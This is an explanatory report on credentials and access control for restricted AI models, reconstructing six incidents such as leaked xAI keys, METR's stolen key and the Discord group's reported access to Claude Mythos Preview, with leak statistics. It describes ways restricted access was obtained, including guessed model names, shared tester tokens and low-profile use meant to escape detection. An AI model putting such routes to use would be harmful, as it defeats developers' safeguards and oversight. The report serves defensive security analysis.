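# Access control and credentials for unreleased and restricted AI models

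## What is a restricted model endpoint, and what does a key to one open?

Companies that develop large AI models mostly keep them on servers under their own control or a cloud provider's. A customer's software sends text over the internet to a network address, the endpoint, and the model's answer comes back from there. Most endpoints serve anyone who opens an account and pays. A restricted endpoint serves a model, or a version of one, that only approved people or organisations may use: a model that has not come out yet, for example, or one that runs without its usual safety filters. Approved users identify themselves with a credential. Usually this is an API key, a long secret string that their software attaches to every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the means by which one program calls another.)

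Access control covers who gets such a credential, what it permits and when it stops working. Most of the methods are fairly old and common to web services. The stakes are newer because the credential protects the use of a model, rather than stored data such as someone's photos. A stolen key lets the thief use a system that may be very good at breaking into computers and that its developer had decided not to offer to the public.

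### The path of a request

For example, a program, or client, that sends a question to Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, writes a message containing the model's name and the question. It puts the key in a header, a line at the top of the message. *Authentication*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the header's form as "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the key.

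The server at the endpoint first authenticates the request, which means establishing who sent it. It looks up the key and finds the account it belongs to. If the key is malformed, expired or revoked, the server refuses the request with error code 401, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. The server then checks what the account is allowed to do, a step called authorisation. A valid key without the necessary permission gets error 403. The server also checks usage, and returns error 429 if the organisation has passed its rate limit or monthly spending cap. If the request passes these checks, it goes to the model, and the server returns the answer with a unique request ID that the customer and Anthropic can use to find the exchange later.

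The customer's terms determine how much the provider logs beyond such an ID. Under "zero data retention", the provider does not keep the prompts and answers. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention by default for its restricted Mythos models, to monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a temporary exception for some security customers who already had zero retention.

Authorisation for a restricted model can involve much more than one lookup. The help page for Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, lists what OpenAI requires before a request can reach its GPT-6 Cyber model. OpenAI must have approved the organisation for the programme's upper tier, Daybreak Red, and then separately for GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak Red is off by default, so an owner at the organisation must have switched it on for a specific project. The request must carry a key from that project, come from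 an internet address on an approved list, and name both the model and the programme. A thief who copied only the key and tried it from a computer elsewhere would fail the address check.

Much of the permission is therefore in the provider's records rather than in the key. An entitlement is the provider's record that a given account may use a given model, and it can change while the key stays the same. When a lab grants a new model to a whole account, every unrestricted key on that account may gain access to it at once, including one left in a script a year ago.

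### Why possession is enough

An API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever holds it, without further proof. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The alternative is proof of possession, in which the client uses a private cryptographic key to show that it is the rightful holder, without ever sending that key. An eavesdropper who copies a request containing an API key obtains the key, but copying a proof-of-possession request does not give them the means to make new ones.

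A thief can therefore steal a bearer credential by copying it. The owner's copy still works, so nothing appears to be missing. The server attributes the thief's requests to the owner, so the log shows what looks like normal activity by an approved evaluator. The key can leak from any place where it is stored or sent. Anthropic tells developers to keep keys out of code that runs in a web browser, since any visitor to the page can read them there. Jones and Hardt advise against putting a token in a web address, because servers tend to log addresses.

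Keys also differ in the identity attached to them. At Anthropic, a personal key is tied to a named user and a service account key to a named program. Both stop working when the organisation removes that identity. An older type, the workspace key, is tied to neither and can keep working after the person who created it leaves. Anthropic now recommends personal or service account keys or, for production systems, workload identity federation, which replaces the permanent key with short-lived tokens. These tokens are still bearer credentials, so anyone who holds one can use it before it expires.

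### What labs withhold, and who receives it

Labs restrict access to unreleased models, models without their safeguards, models' hidden reasoning text, and models reserved for vetted users. One outside party may have access to several of these at once. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). It had API access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (judging by the name, one without guardrails) and the model's raw reasoning.

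Evaluators need access to a model before its release if their findings are to affect the decision to release it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also notes that testers who have only the commercial product face guardrails that hide what the model could do, and rate limits that may leave them with too few samples for sound statistics. Governments want early access for similar reasons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But government institutes aren't guaranteed access. Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing before its September 2026 launch, although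 similar American organisations did get it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Companies get early models too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement for that model, includes praise from early-access partners and describes a trial at the investment firm Millennium, where the model traced a rare crash that had puzzled the firm's engineers for years. Early access gives the lab product testing as well as publicity. Anthropic also commissioned two outside organisations to attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Such contractors need access to the model with its safeguards working, not with them removed.

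"Safeguards removed" can mean two things. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a version without that training is a "helpful-only" model. They also use classifiers, separate filters that inspect the model's inputs and outputs, which they can disable for one customer while leaving them on for everyone else. AISI runs some tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the model's underlying ability. It has also had helpful-only models, which the law firm Burges Salmon mentions in a summary of AISI's work on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CAISI frequently receives models with reduced or absent safeguards, also to measure underlying ability. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Someone who stole the evaluator's key could do the same without being vetted.

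The chain of thought is the hidden reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Evaluators read it to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is declining to, and to spot dangerous reasoning that doesn't appear in the answer. Labs have commercial and safety reasons to hide it, because a competitor can use it for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and then release the copy without adequate safeguards. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one known method of extracting the model's reasoning, in which customers edited earlier parts of a conversation.

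Models for vetted users are the newest of these arrangements and probably the largest by number of people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving from limiting what its models can do to checking who gets the most sensitive abilities, with plans to reach thousands of individuals. Security staff need this access because much defensive work, such as hunting for exploitable flaws, looks just like an attack. Public and restricted models can be the same underlying model with different safeguards, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can buy.

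Sometimes a government decides which models are restricted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and lifted the restriction about three weeks later. While the order was in force, a key that had been ordinary in May opened a government-restricted model.

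None of these arrangements requires the developer to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The weights can stay on the developer's servers, and the key holder only sends text in and gets text back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls such models closed, unlike open models, whose weights anyone may download. A developer can cut off a key, but a thief who has copied the weights can run the model indefinitely without a key, filter or log.

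### How METR ranks its keys

An organisation that holds keys to many models from several labs has to decide which keys to guard most closely. In August 2026, METR published a post about attacks on its own systems. The post sorts company data into four categories by sensitivity and places credentials in the two middle ones (METR, 2026).

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results already public | None listed |
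| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | API keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or with hidden chain of thought | API keys to hidden chain of thought, non-public models, or models without production safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

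The scheme puts a key in the same category as the outputs it can produce. That is sensible, although if anything it understates how sensitive the key is. Someone who steals a key can keep generating new transcripts on subjects they choose, rather than being limited to those in a stolen folder.

In a footnote, METR calls the taxonomy simplified and mentions finer gradations, such as models that require identity checks on their users ("know your customer" rules) and models with special settings enabled for METR. It places otherwise public models with zero data retention in category 2, and models with safeguards disabled or under government restrictions on access in category 3. It does not say where a model that only requires an identity check belongs. Judging by the other placements, a key to Mythos 5.2 seems to belong in category 3, since the vetting exists because the safeguards are looser.

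Placing keys with zero data retention in category 2 is debatable. They belong there if keys are ranked by what they open, because they open the same model as any paying customer's key. But a thief would prefer one, because the provider has fewer records to search afterwards. The labs seem to take that concern seriously for their restricted models. OpenAI does not include zero retention in Daybreak approval, and a GPT-6 Cyber project that has it must set up a separate form of safety processing.

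Under this ranking, METR puts categories 3 and 4 behind information barriers, and researchers who handle only the first two face fewer obstacles. In an earlier description of its security, METR (2026) explains that only the researchers on a given evaluation can query a non-public model or see its outputs, and that everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also runs its own checks on these researchers' requests before they reach the endpoint. A researcher must log in to reach the internal network, where a proxy (a server that relays requests) checks a token with each request.

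### What a lost key costs

METR's categories grade keys by what they open. The damage from losing one also depends on how fast the thief can use it and on how long it keeps working. As a rough model:

damage = harm per request × requests per hour × hours until the key stops working

The first term depends on the key's scope and the account's entitlements. Rate limits and spending caps restrict the second. The third ends when the key expires or when somebody notices the theft and revokes the key. Hurel and colleagues, whose report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, list credential compromise and access persistence as separate risks. This fits, since a leaked key may soon stop working and access can persist without any leak.

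A harmless-looking key can be expensive because the loss is the rate of spending multiplied by the time the key keeps working. In March 2026, a thief took one of METR's category 2 keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, an average of nearly $29,000 a day. If the spending was steady, a key that expired after one day would have cut the loss by about 95 per cent.

Keys are long-lived partly because evaluations take time, not only because people are careless. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators need access for that whole period, although a series of shorter-lived credentials could provide it.

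The multiplication is also only an approximation. It works best for harms that accumulate, such as spending or the large-scale copying of outputs. But a single request can do harm if it confirms that an unreleased model exists or yields a working attack on a hospital's network. Neither a spending cap nor a three-hour expiry time would prevent that.

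## How have keys and logins to restricted models been lost or misused?

Journalists or the victims have described six incidents between November 2024 and May 2026 in enough detail to reconstruct them. In two of them, people with xAI keys accidentally published the keys. An attacker stole a key from METR in March 2026, and METR nearly lost sensitive transcripts in May. In the other two, testers with legitimate access to OpenAI's Sora and, reportedly, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview let in people the developer had not approved. METR's stolen key gave access only to public models, so the theft wasn't strictly a loss of restricted access, but it is good evidence on what keeps a thief from getting further.

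### Two xAI keys on GitHub

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. In early 2025 a member of its technical staff put code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and the code contained the employee's xAI API key. Anyone who found the page could copy it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported the leak on 1 May, after a security consultant named Philippe Caturegli had drawn attention to it on LinkedIn.

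GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked credentials, found that the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose. These included an unreleased version of Grok, a development version, and models with names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought that xAI had fine-tuned some of them on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

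GitGuardian had sent the employee an automated alert about the key on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told it to file a report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A few hours later, the code repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity does not report whether xAI also revoked the key. If it did not, anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it.

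KrebsOnSecurity reports no misuse, and xAI did not answer its questions, so the extent of any harm is unknown. Caturegli saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data, but warned that models trained on proprietary data might expose some of it. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, suggested that an attacker could tweak a model or plant code in the supply chain. That seems to go beyond the evidence, since the published findings show only that the key could be used to send queries.

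Revocation failed here because the alert went to the person who had made the mistake and apparently to no one else. The key also gave access to many models, and most engineers presumably don't need to query every model a company has. If xAI had issued a separate key for each project, the same mistake might have exposed only one or two models.

Another key leaked on 13 July 2025, when Marko Elez, who worked at Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a script containing an xAI key to GitHub. A second report by KrebsOnSecurity (2025) notes that Elez had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining the government, but does not explain how a government employee came to hold a working xAI key. He may have kept access from an earlier job or had a current arrangement with xAI.

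GitGuardian again flagged the leak first. Caturegli said that this key also opened dozens of models, at least 52, the newest of which xAI had created on 9 July, four days before the upload. It is unclear how many of the 52 were unreleased. Caturegli emailed Elez, and the repository soon came down, but revocation again lagged, and the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its report on 14 July.

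In May, KrebsOnSecurity described the person behind the earlier leak as a member of xAI's technical staff, but in July it called them another DOGE employee. The May description is probably more accurate, since it appeared in the full account of that leak.

### METR's stolen key

The METR researcher whose key went missing in March 2026 had no access to unreleased models or other sensitive data. The researcher was running AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, on a personal server rented from Amazon, and the server held a key to METR's account for public models. METR says the researcher deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But the app on it was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote it from plain-language instructions, and the login had a fail-open flaw, which let everyone in when the check failed. The server stayed open to strangers for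 several days.

METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for hastily built AI apps that might contain keys. The theft seems to have taken little skill. The attacker asked an agent on the server for its API key and got it, then set up a way to log back in.

Over the next three weeks the attacker used up the roughly $600,000 worth of credits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this was the commercial value of the usage rather than a direct loss to METR, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. This also meant that METR had no bill that would have forced a stop, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on a key like this one.

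METR was used to heavy traffic from its own evaluations, but it eventually recognised that the extra usage came from none of them and traced it to the server. It revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the machine, wiped the laptop and alerted the developer. METR and its outside security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key. METR has since tightened its rules about putting its credentials on personal machines. It also reviews researchers' apps before they go public and has added spending alerts where it can.

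The login failed, as did any rule that should have kept METR's key off a personal server, but separating keys by sensitivity limited the damage. The attacker had a working key for three weeks and still could not reach an unreleased model, because METR had never given this researcher a key that opened one. Most other protections depend on somebody noticing a problem, but this one worked even though METR took weeks to notice. If METR had used a single key for all its work, the attacker would have gained access to unreleased models, possibly from several labs.

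METR's separation determined who held sensitive keys, but it did not stop a researcher from copying a key to an unsafe place. A colleague with access to an unreleased model could in principle have made the same mistake. The damage would probably have been smaller than with an ordinary key, because those colleagues use METR's internal proxy, and a token for that proxy should be of little use to someone outside METR's network.

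### METR's misfiled transcripts

In early May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to the most capable AI models. METR saw them probe its public systems, using AI agents for much of the searching. They tried logins stolen from other services, a method called credential stuffing, and tried to get access tokens. They also scanned new services as METR launched them and sent phishing messages to staff.

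Around the same time, METR exposed some data by its own mistake. Its public website for reading transcripts of model evaluations let visitors send queries to a database. By default the queries returned only public data, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished results as well. METR meant the database to hold only material from public models, but some outputs from sensitive models, METR's category 3, had got into it by accident. A thief could have learned from them what an unreleased model can do, or seen a model's hidden reasoning.

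An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took the service offline and paid a reward. METR doesn't say how long the data was reachable. The attackers had probed the same endpoint in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or obtained anything non-public. It considers a theft highly unlikely because the attackers would have had to find the bug, identify the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering an error message.

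METR says in a footnote that after the tip-off it shut down nearly all its public services, including this endpoint. A few days later it switched the endpoint back on without having noticed the bug. Luckily, the attackers did not try it again.

The failure was in how the data was sorted. A barrier around category 3 protects only the material that staff put behind it. A sensitive transcript stored in the wrong database gets that database's weaker protection, and the mistake may not trigger an alarm because each system is working as configured. Keys may be easier to sort than transcripts, because an organisation can test which models a key opens, as GitGuardian did with xAI's. A transcript from an unreleased model can look much like one from a public model.

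METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a misconfigured website can't reach internal data. This would have contained the bug, but it wouldn't protect sensitive transcripts that someone copied into the public environment, so sorting the transcripts still matters. METR has also hired a security lead, shut down old infrastructure it no longer needed, and given its credentials shorter lifetimes and fewer permissions.

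### Sora and its invited artists

In November 2024, OpenAI had not yet released its video generator, Sora, but had given some artists, designers and filmmakers early access in exchange for feedback. On 26 November, a group of these testers calling themselves Sora PR Puppets opened it to everyone. According to Digital Trends, they used authentication tokens to build a public web page for Sora. Visitors entered a description of a video, and the page used the testers' access to generate it.

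The page was on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with an open letter to OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) described the leak as a protest against what the group considered exploitation. In the letter, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024), the artists complained that OpenAI had promised them roles as testers and creative partners but was using them for "art washing". More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024), presumably far more than helped build the page.

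The page that artists used to leak OpenAI's Sora video model in protest at unpaid work stayed up for about three hours before Hugging Face or OpenAI cut it off. OpenAI also apparently blocked Sora for all its early users, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The company rejected the artists' accusations, saying that taking part was voluntary and that testers only had to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details.

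OpenAI's agreement with the testers failed to prevent the misuse, but no technical control seems to have malfunctioned. OpenAI had chosen the testers, and Sora accepted their requests because their tokens were genuine. Vetting can establish who someone is, but it can't do much about a tester who later falls out with the company.

This leak was short because the artists wanted everyone to know about it. If a tester had quietly sold access through a private page, the activity might have looked in OpenAI's logs like an artist using the model heavily. The general shutdown suggests that OpenAI either could not quickly tell whose tokens the page was using or did not want to risk getting it wrong. OpenAI said hundreds of artists had taken part in the programme, so a protest by a few people seems to have ended access for many others.

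### Claude Mythos Preview

If the reports are right, the Mythos case is the most serious of the six, but its facts are also the least settled. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic instead gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations. They were to use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

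Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person and documents. According to The Next Web, the group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

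Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces more of the Bloomberg story. Contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name gave the anonymous person permission to use Anthropic models and software for evaluating them. The group belonged to a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. The group guessed Mythos's location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that does training work for AI developers.

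Bloomberg's main source seems to have been a participant, which makes the description of the method more credible but the reassurances less so. The person said the group wanted to play with new models rather than cause damage, and that it built things like simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts. But the stated reason for avoiding those prompts was to escape detection. The person also said the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

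Anthropic confirmed much less, telling Euronews (2026) that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorised access" through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. In that statement, Anthropic didn't explicitly confirm that anyone got in. It also didn't mention other unreleased models, how the group was able to connect, or whether the company had noticed anything before Bloomberg did.

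Outside commentators, none of whom claimed to have seen the vendor's system, offered explanations of how the users got in, with varying amounts of evidence. Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe told eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users had reportedly got in just by changing a model name. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, blamed a contractor, a predictable address and a lucky guess on launch day. The Next Web concluded that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's.

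A guessed address should not have been enough. The contractor's credential was real, so it would have passed authentication, but it should have failed authorisation unless the contractor's account had an entitlement to Mythos. There are at least three ways this could have come about:

- Anthropic had given the contracting company access to Mythos on purpose, and the worker used it without permission.
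- The company's entitlement covered unreleased Anthropic models in general, so it included Mythos as soon as the model went live.
- The vendor ran its own relay to Anthropic's models, and the relay passed on requests for any model without checking who was asking.

If the first explanation is right, the case closely resembles Sora, since an approved person shared access against the rules and the technical controls worked as designed. The second would be a failure of Anthropic's entitlements, and the third mostly a failure of the vendor's. Anthropic's mention of a vendor environment fits all three. The claim that the group could use other unreleased models, if true, somewhat favours the second or third, since both would open many models at once. In those two cases, access was restricted by keeping the location secret instead of by checking permissions.

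It is also unclear when the access ended. Two days after Bloomberg's report, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg as saying that the group still had access. Parameter later wrote that Anthropic had detected the group after two weeks and cut it off. But two weeks is also the time between the launch and Bloomberg's report, and TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* says that a reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the access. The simplest reading is that Anthropic learned of it from the press, although it may have known more than it said.

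Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. On 27 May, seven weeks after the launch, *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still separated what was known from what was being verified. Without a published result, other labs can't tell whether to check their own entitlements or their vendors' relays.

### How the cases compare

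| Case | What the access opened | How long it lasted | Who noticed | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, November 2024 | One unreleased video model | About 3 hours | The leakers announced it | Agreement with testers |
| xAI, spring 2025 | At least 60 private or fine-tuned models | At least 59 days | GitGuardian | Revocation and scope |
| xAI, July 2025 | At least 52 models, some possibly public | At least a day | GitGuardian | Revocation and scope |
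| METR, March 2026 | Public models | About 3 weeks | METR | Login on a personal server |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos and reportedly other unreleased models | Reportedly 2 weeks or more | Apparently a reporter | Probably entitlement or the agreement with the contractor |
| METR, May 2026 | Transcripts, some from sensitive models, with no sign of theft | Not published | An independent researcher | Sorting of data |

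None of these accounts describes anyone breaking into a developer's own servers. In five of the six cases, someone with legitimate access either left a key where strangers could get it or let other people use it. The exception is METR's May incident, where the weak point was again at a partner rather than at a lab.

In both the xAI leaks and METR's March theft, someone carelessly left a working key where outsiders could reach it. The xAI keys gave access to dozens of models, while METR's gave access only to models the public could already buy. But METR's theft is the only one of these incidents with a known bill. An attacker found METR's server within days and used the key heavily, whereas nobody has shown that a stranger used either xAI key. The number of models a key opens affects what a thief could do with it, but tells us little about whether someone will steal it.

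In both the Sora and Mythos cases, insiders apparently extended their access to others. The artists who shared Sora announced the leak and had about three hours of access. The Discord group using Mythos kept its requests dull and reportedly had access for at least two weeks. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but the difference is what one would expect if publicity, rather than the developers' monitoring, exposed these leaks.

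### How many cases go unreported?

No one has a reliable count of how often keys and logins to restricted models have been lost or misused. Six known cases would imply a total of 12 if half of all cases become public, and 120 if one in twenty does. Nothing published so far shows which figure is closer.

How these six became known suggests that the fraction is low. The artists wanted publicity, a member of the Discord group talked to a reporter, and Caturegli posted about xAI's first leak. METR voluntarily published an account of its own mistakes on 31 August, about five months after the key theft. There is no good evidence that the model's developer noticed first in any of the six. A criminal who wants to keep using a stolen key has good reason to stay quiet, and a company that wants to keep its customers may too.

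GitGuardian had found the key in the first xAI leak by 2 March, but the public heard nothing until around the end of April. If the employee had revoked the key on the day of the alert, the leak would probably never have been reported. Leaks that are fixed that quickly may be common and mostly harmless, so unreported exposures probably far outnumber unreported thefts.

The partners' size is another reason to expect more cases. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the approved companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Even if each person is very trustworthy, the combined risk can be substantial. In an invented example, if 5,000 people can use a model and each independently has a one in 5,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year, the chance that at least one of them does so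 is about 63 per cent.

Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. That doesn't follow, because the group reportedly had a contractor among its members, and a foreign intelligence service would have needed a comparable way in. Such services do recruit insiders, so it is plausible that China got in, but Lindner offered no evidence that it had.

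There may have been other problems with access to Mythos. An article on the website of US Representative Liccardo's office mentions that the Trump administration grew concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access. That company was an approved user, so the concern may have been about Anthropic's choice of partner rather than a lost credential. Parameter, a weaker source, refers to at least one more case of unauthorised access after the Discord group's. Neither source gives enough detail to add a seventh row to the table.

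## How do API keys leak, and how fast are they used once they do?

Six incidents are too few to show how keys usually leak or what thieves usually do with them. But ordinary API keys, which give access to public AI models, cloud accounts and payment systems, leak often enough for researchers to count the leaks. People store and mishandle keys to restricted models in much the same ways, so these counts are a fair guide to how such a key would leak, though a weaker guide to what would happen to it afterwards.

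### Public code

Programmers often write a key into their code for convenience, then publish the code. Both xAI leaks happened this way. GitGuardian detected about 23.8 million secrets in code added to public GitHub repositories during 2024, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) put the figure for 2025 at 28.65 million and found that leaks of keys to AI services had risen by 81 per cent.

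These totals are a poor guide to how many keys a thief could use. The 2024 count comes from a company that sells leak detection, and a detector can match a string that was never a key or a key that no longer works. The 2025 survey gives the number of working secrets for one kind of file, the configuration files for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software). Of the 24,008 secrets in those files, 2,117 were valid, or about 9 per cent. At that rate, the full 2025 count would include about 2.5 million working keys, but the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

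MCP is likely to produce more leaks of this kind. *Agent Authenticator* also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88 per cent needed a credential and 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain limited, expiring tokens.

### Web pages

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched for keys in everything a browser receives when it loads the landing pages of about 10 million popular websites. Scans of source code miss this data. They ran TruffleHog, an open-source tool that recognises secrets by their format, on recordings of the page loads from September 2025. For 14 services, they then tested each candidate key with a harmless request that succeeds only if the key works.

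Of about 2 million candidates, 1,748 worked. Most of the others were random identifiers on web pages that matched GitHub's older token format. OpenAI's format is more distinctive, and 181 of the 1,037 candidates that matched it worked. Demir and colleagues attribute the failures of such well-formed keys to owners having already revoked or replaced them. The count of 1,748 is a lower bound because the researchers didn't test keys for Anthropic, xAI or hundreds of other services.

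About 84 per cent of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, and most of those were in bundles, which are single files that a build tool makes from many scripts. A programmer may follow good practice and refer to a key only by the name of a setting, but a misconfigured build tool replaces the name with the key itself and puts the result on the public site. Scanning the source code would not reveal the problem. Other exposures involved deliberate concealment. One respondent had scrambled the keys to keep scanners from flagging them, and asked the researchers which scrambling method they had detected.

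Exposed keys stayed on the web for an average of 12 months. The damage they could do varied widely. The 119 working GitHub tokens gave access to a total of 9,720 code repositories, but some gave access to none and one gave access to 3,496.

The researchers then emailed the owners, naming the service and the page and giving the first part of the key. More than half of the 9,746 emails bounced, but with some manual searching they reached 1,729 sites. After two weeks, owners had removed about half of the keys from view, reducing the number visible from 1,405 to 706. They had revoked only about a quarter, reducing the number that still worked from 1,175 to 865.

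Removing a key from a page doesn't disable it, so anyone with an old copy of the page can still use it. Sites with OpenAI keys removed 71 per cent of them within two weeks, but OpenAI was one of the services where owners often did this without revoking the keys. Almost six months after the first emails, 660 keys still worked, 56 per cent of the number at the start. Some owners had defensible reasons for leaving a key active, such as that it could only add data to one stream. Others believed their key was harmless until the researchers told them it permitted much more.

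### Prompts and transcripts

AI agents need credentials to act on a user's behalf, and the easiest way to supply one is to paste it into the prompt. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) measured how often users of CAI, an open-source tool for running security agents, do this. CAI sends session logs to its maker, Alias Robotics, unless the user opts out. Over 14 months, the company collected logs from 230,935 sessions. In 1,059 of them, or about one in 218, a user had pasted in at least one credential.

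Those credentials included 232 distinct OpenAI project keys from 112 usernames. Typically, the user pasted in a whole settings file containing several keys and told the agent to carry on. One Anthropic key appeared 109 times in a single session. Mayoral-Vilches filtered out obvious placeholders but does not report testing which keys worked. The rate may also differ for other users, since security testers handle more credentials than most people and should know better how to protect them.

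A pasted key goes to the company that runs the model, to the agent tool's own log and often to monitoring software. In this case the logs also became a dataset, which Alias Robotics offers to partners and customers. The paper describes removing the keys as something done on the recipient's side, so some recipients seem to get them intact. This matters for outside evaluators because much of what they produce and share is transcripts of agents at work, and sharing a transcript also shares any key left in it.

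An API key can enter an agent's context, the text that the model works from, without a user pasting it in. An agent may run a script that prints a key to the screen and then read the output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing detectors, which look for keys in code, do not cover this route. Agents can also publish what they have read. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 101 agents had posted 572 strings that looked like API keys on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. These strings are weak evidence of real leaks, since language models can easily make up a plausible key.

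### Malicious packages and infected computers

Attackers also take keys directly from the computers that hold them. Tampering with a popular software package is an efficient way to do this, because developers install new versions with little checking. Attackers have targeted LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call models from many providers, twice in 2026. In March, an attacker published two malicious versions of it. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the package normally has 95 million downloads a month.

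In October, an attacker used a leaked key that LiteLLM had failed to revoke to release another malicious version. It was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The number of victims is probably lower, because one company's systems may download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to see which AI models the credentials gave access to.

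Malware on personal computers steals logins as well as keys. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a batch of stolen data from 5,871 infected machines, which criminals released free on Telegram in August 2026 to attract paying subscribers. One victim had installed a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV, and the stolen files included session data for OpenAI and ChatGPT. A session token shows that a user has already logged in. Like an API key, it is usually a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it may not need the password or the second login step.

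### Services that hold other companies' keys

Many companies give their API keys to a key-holding service, a third-party tool that stores the keys and calls models on its customers' behalf. Some of these services test AI applications, for instance by having one model grade another's answers, and others help programmers write code. A key-holding service has to send the actual key with each request, so it can't store keys in an irreversibly scrambled form, as a website can with passwords. Because the service must be able to recover every key it holds, an intruder who gains enough control of it can recover them too.

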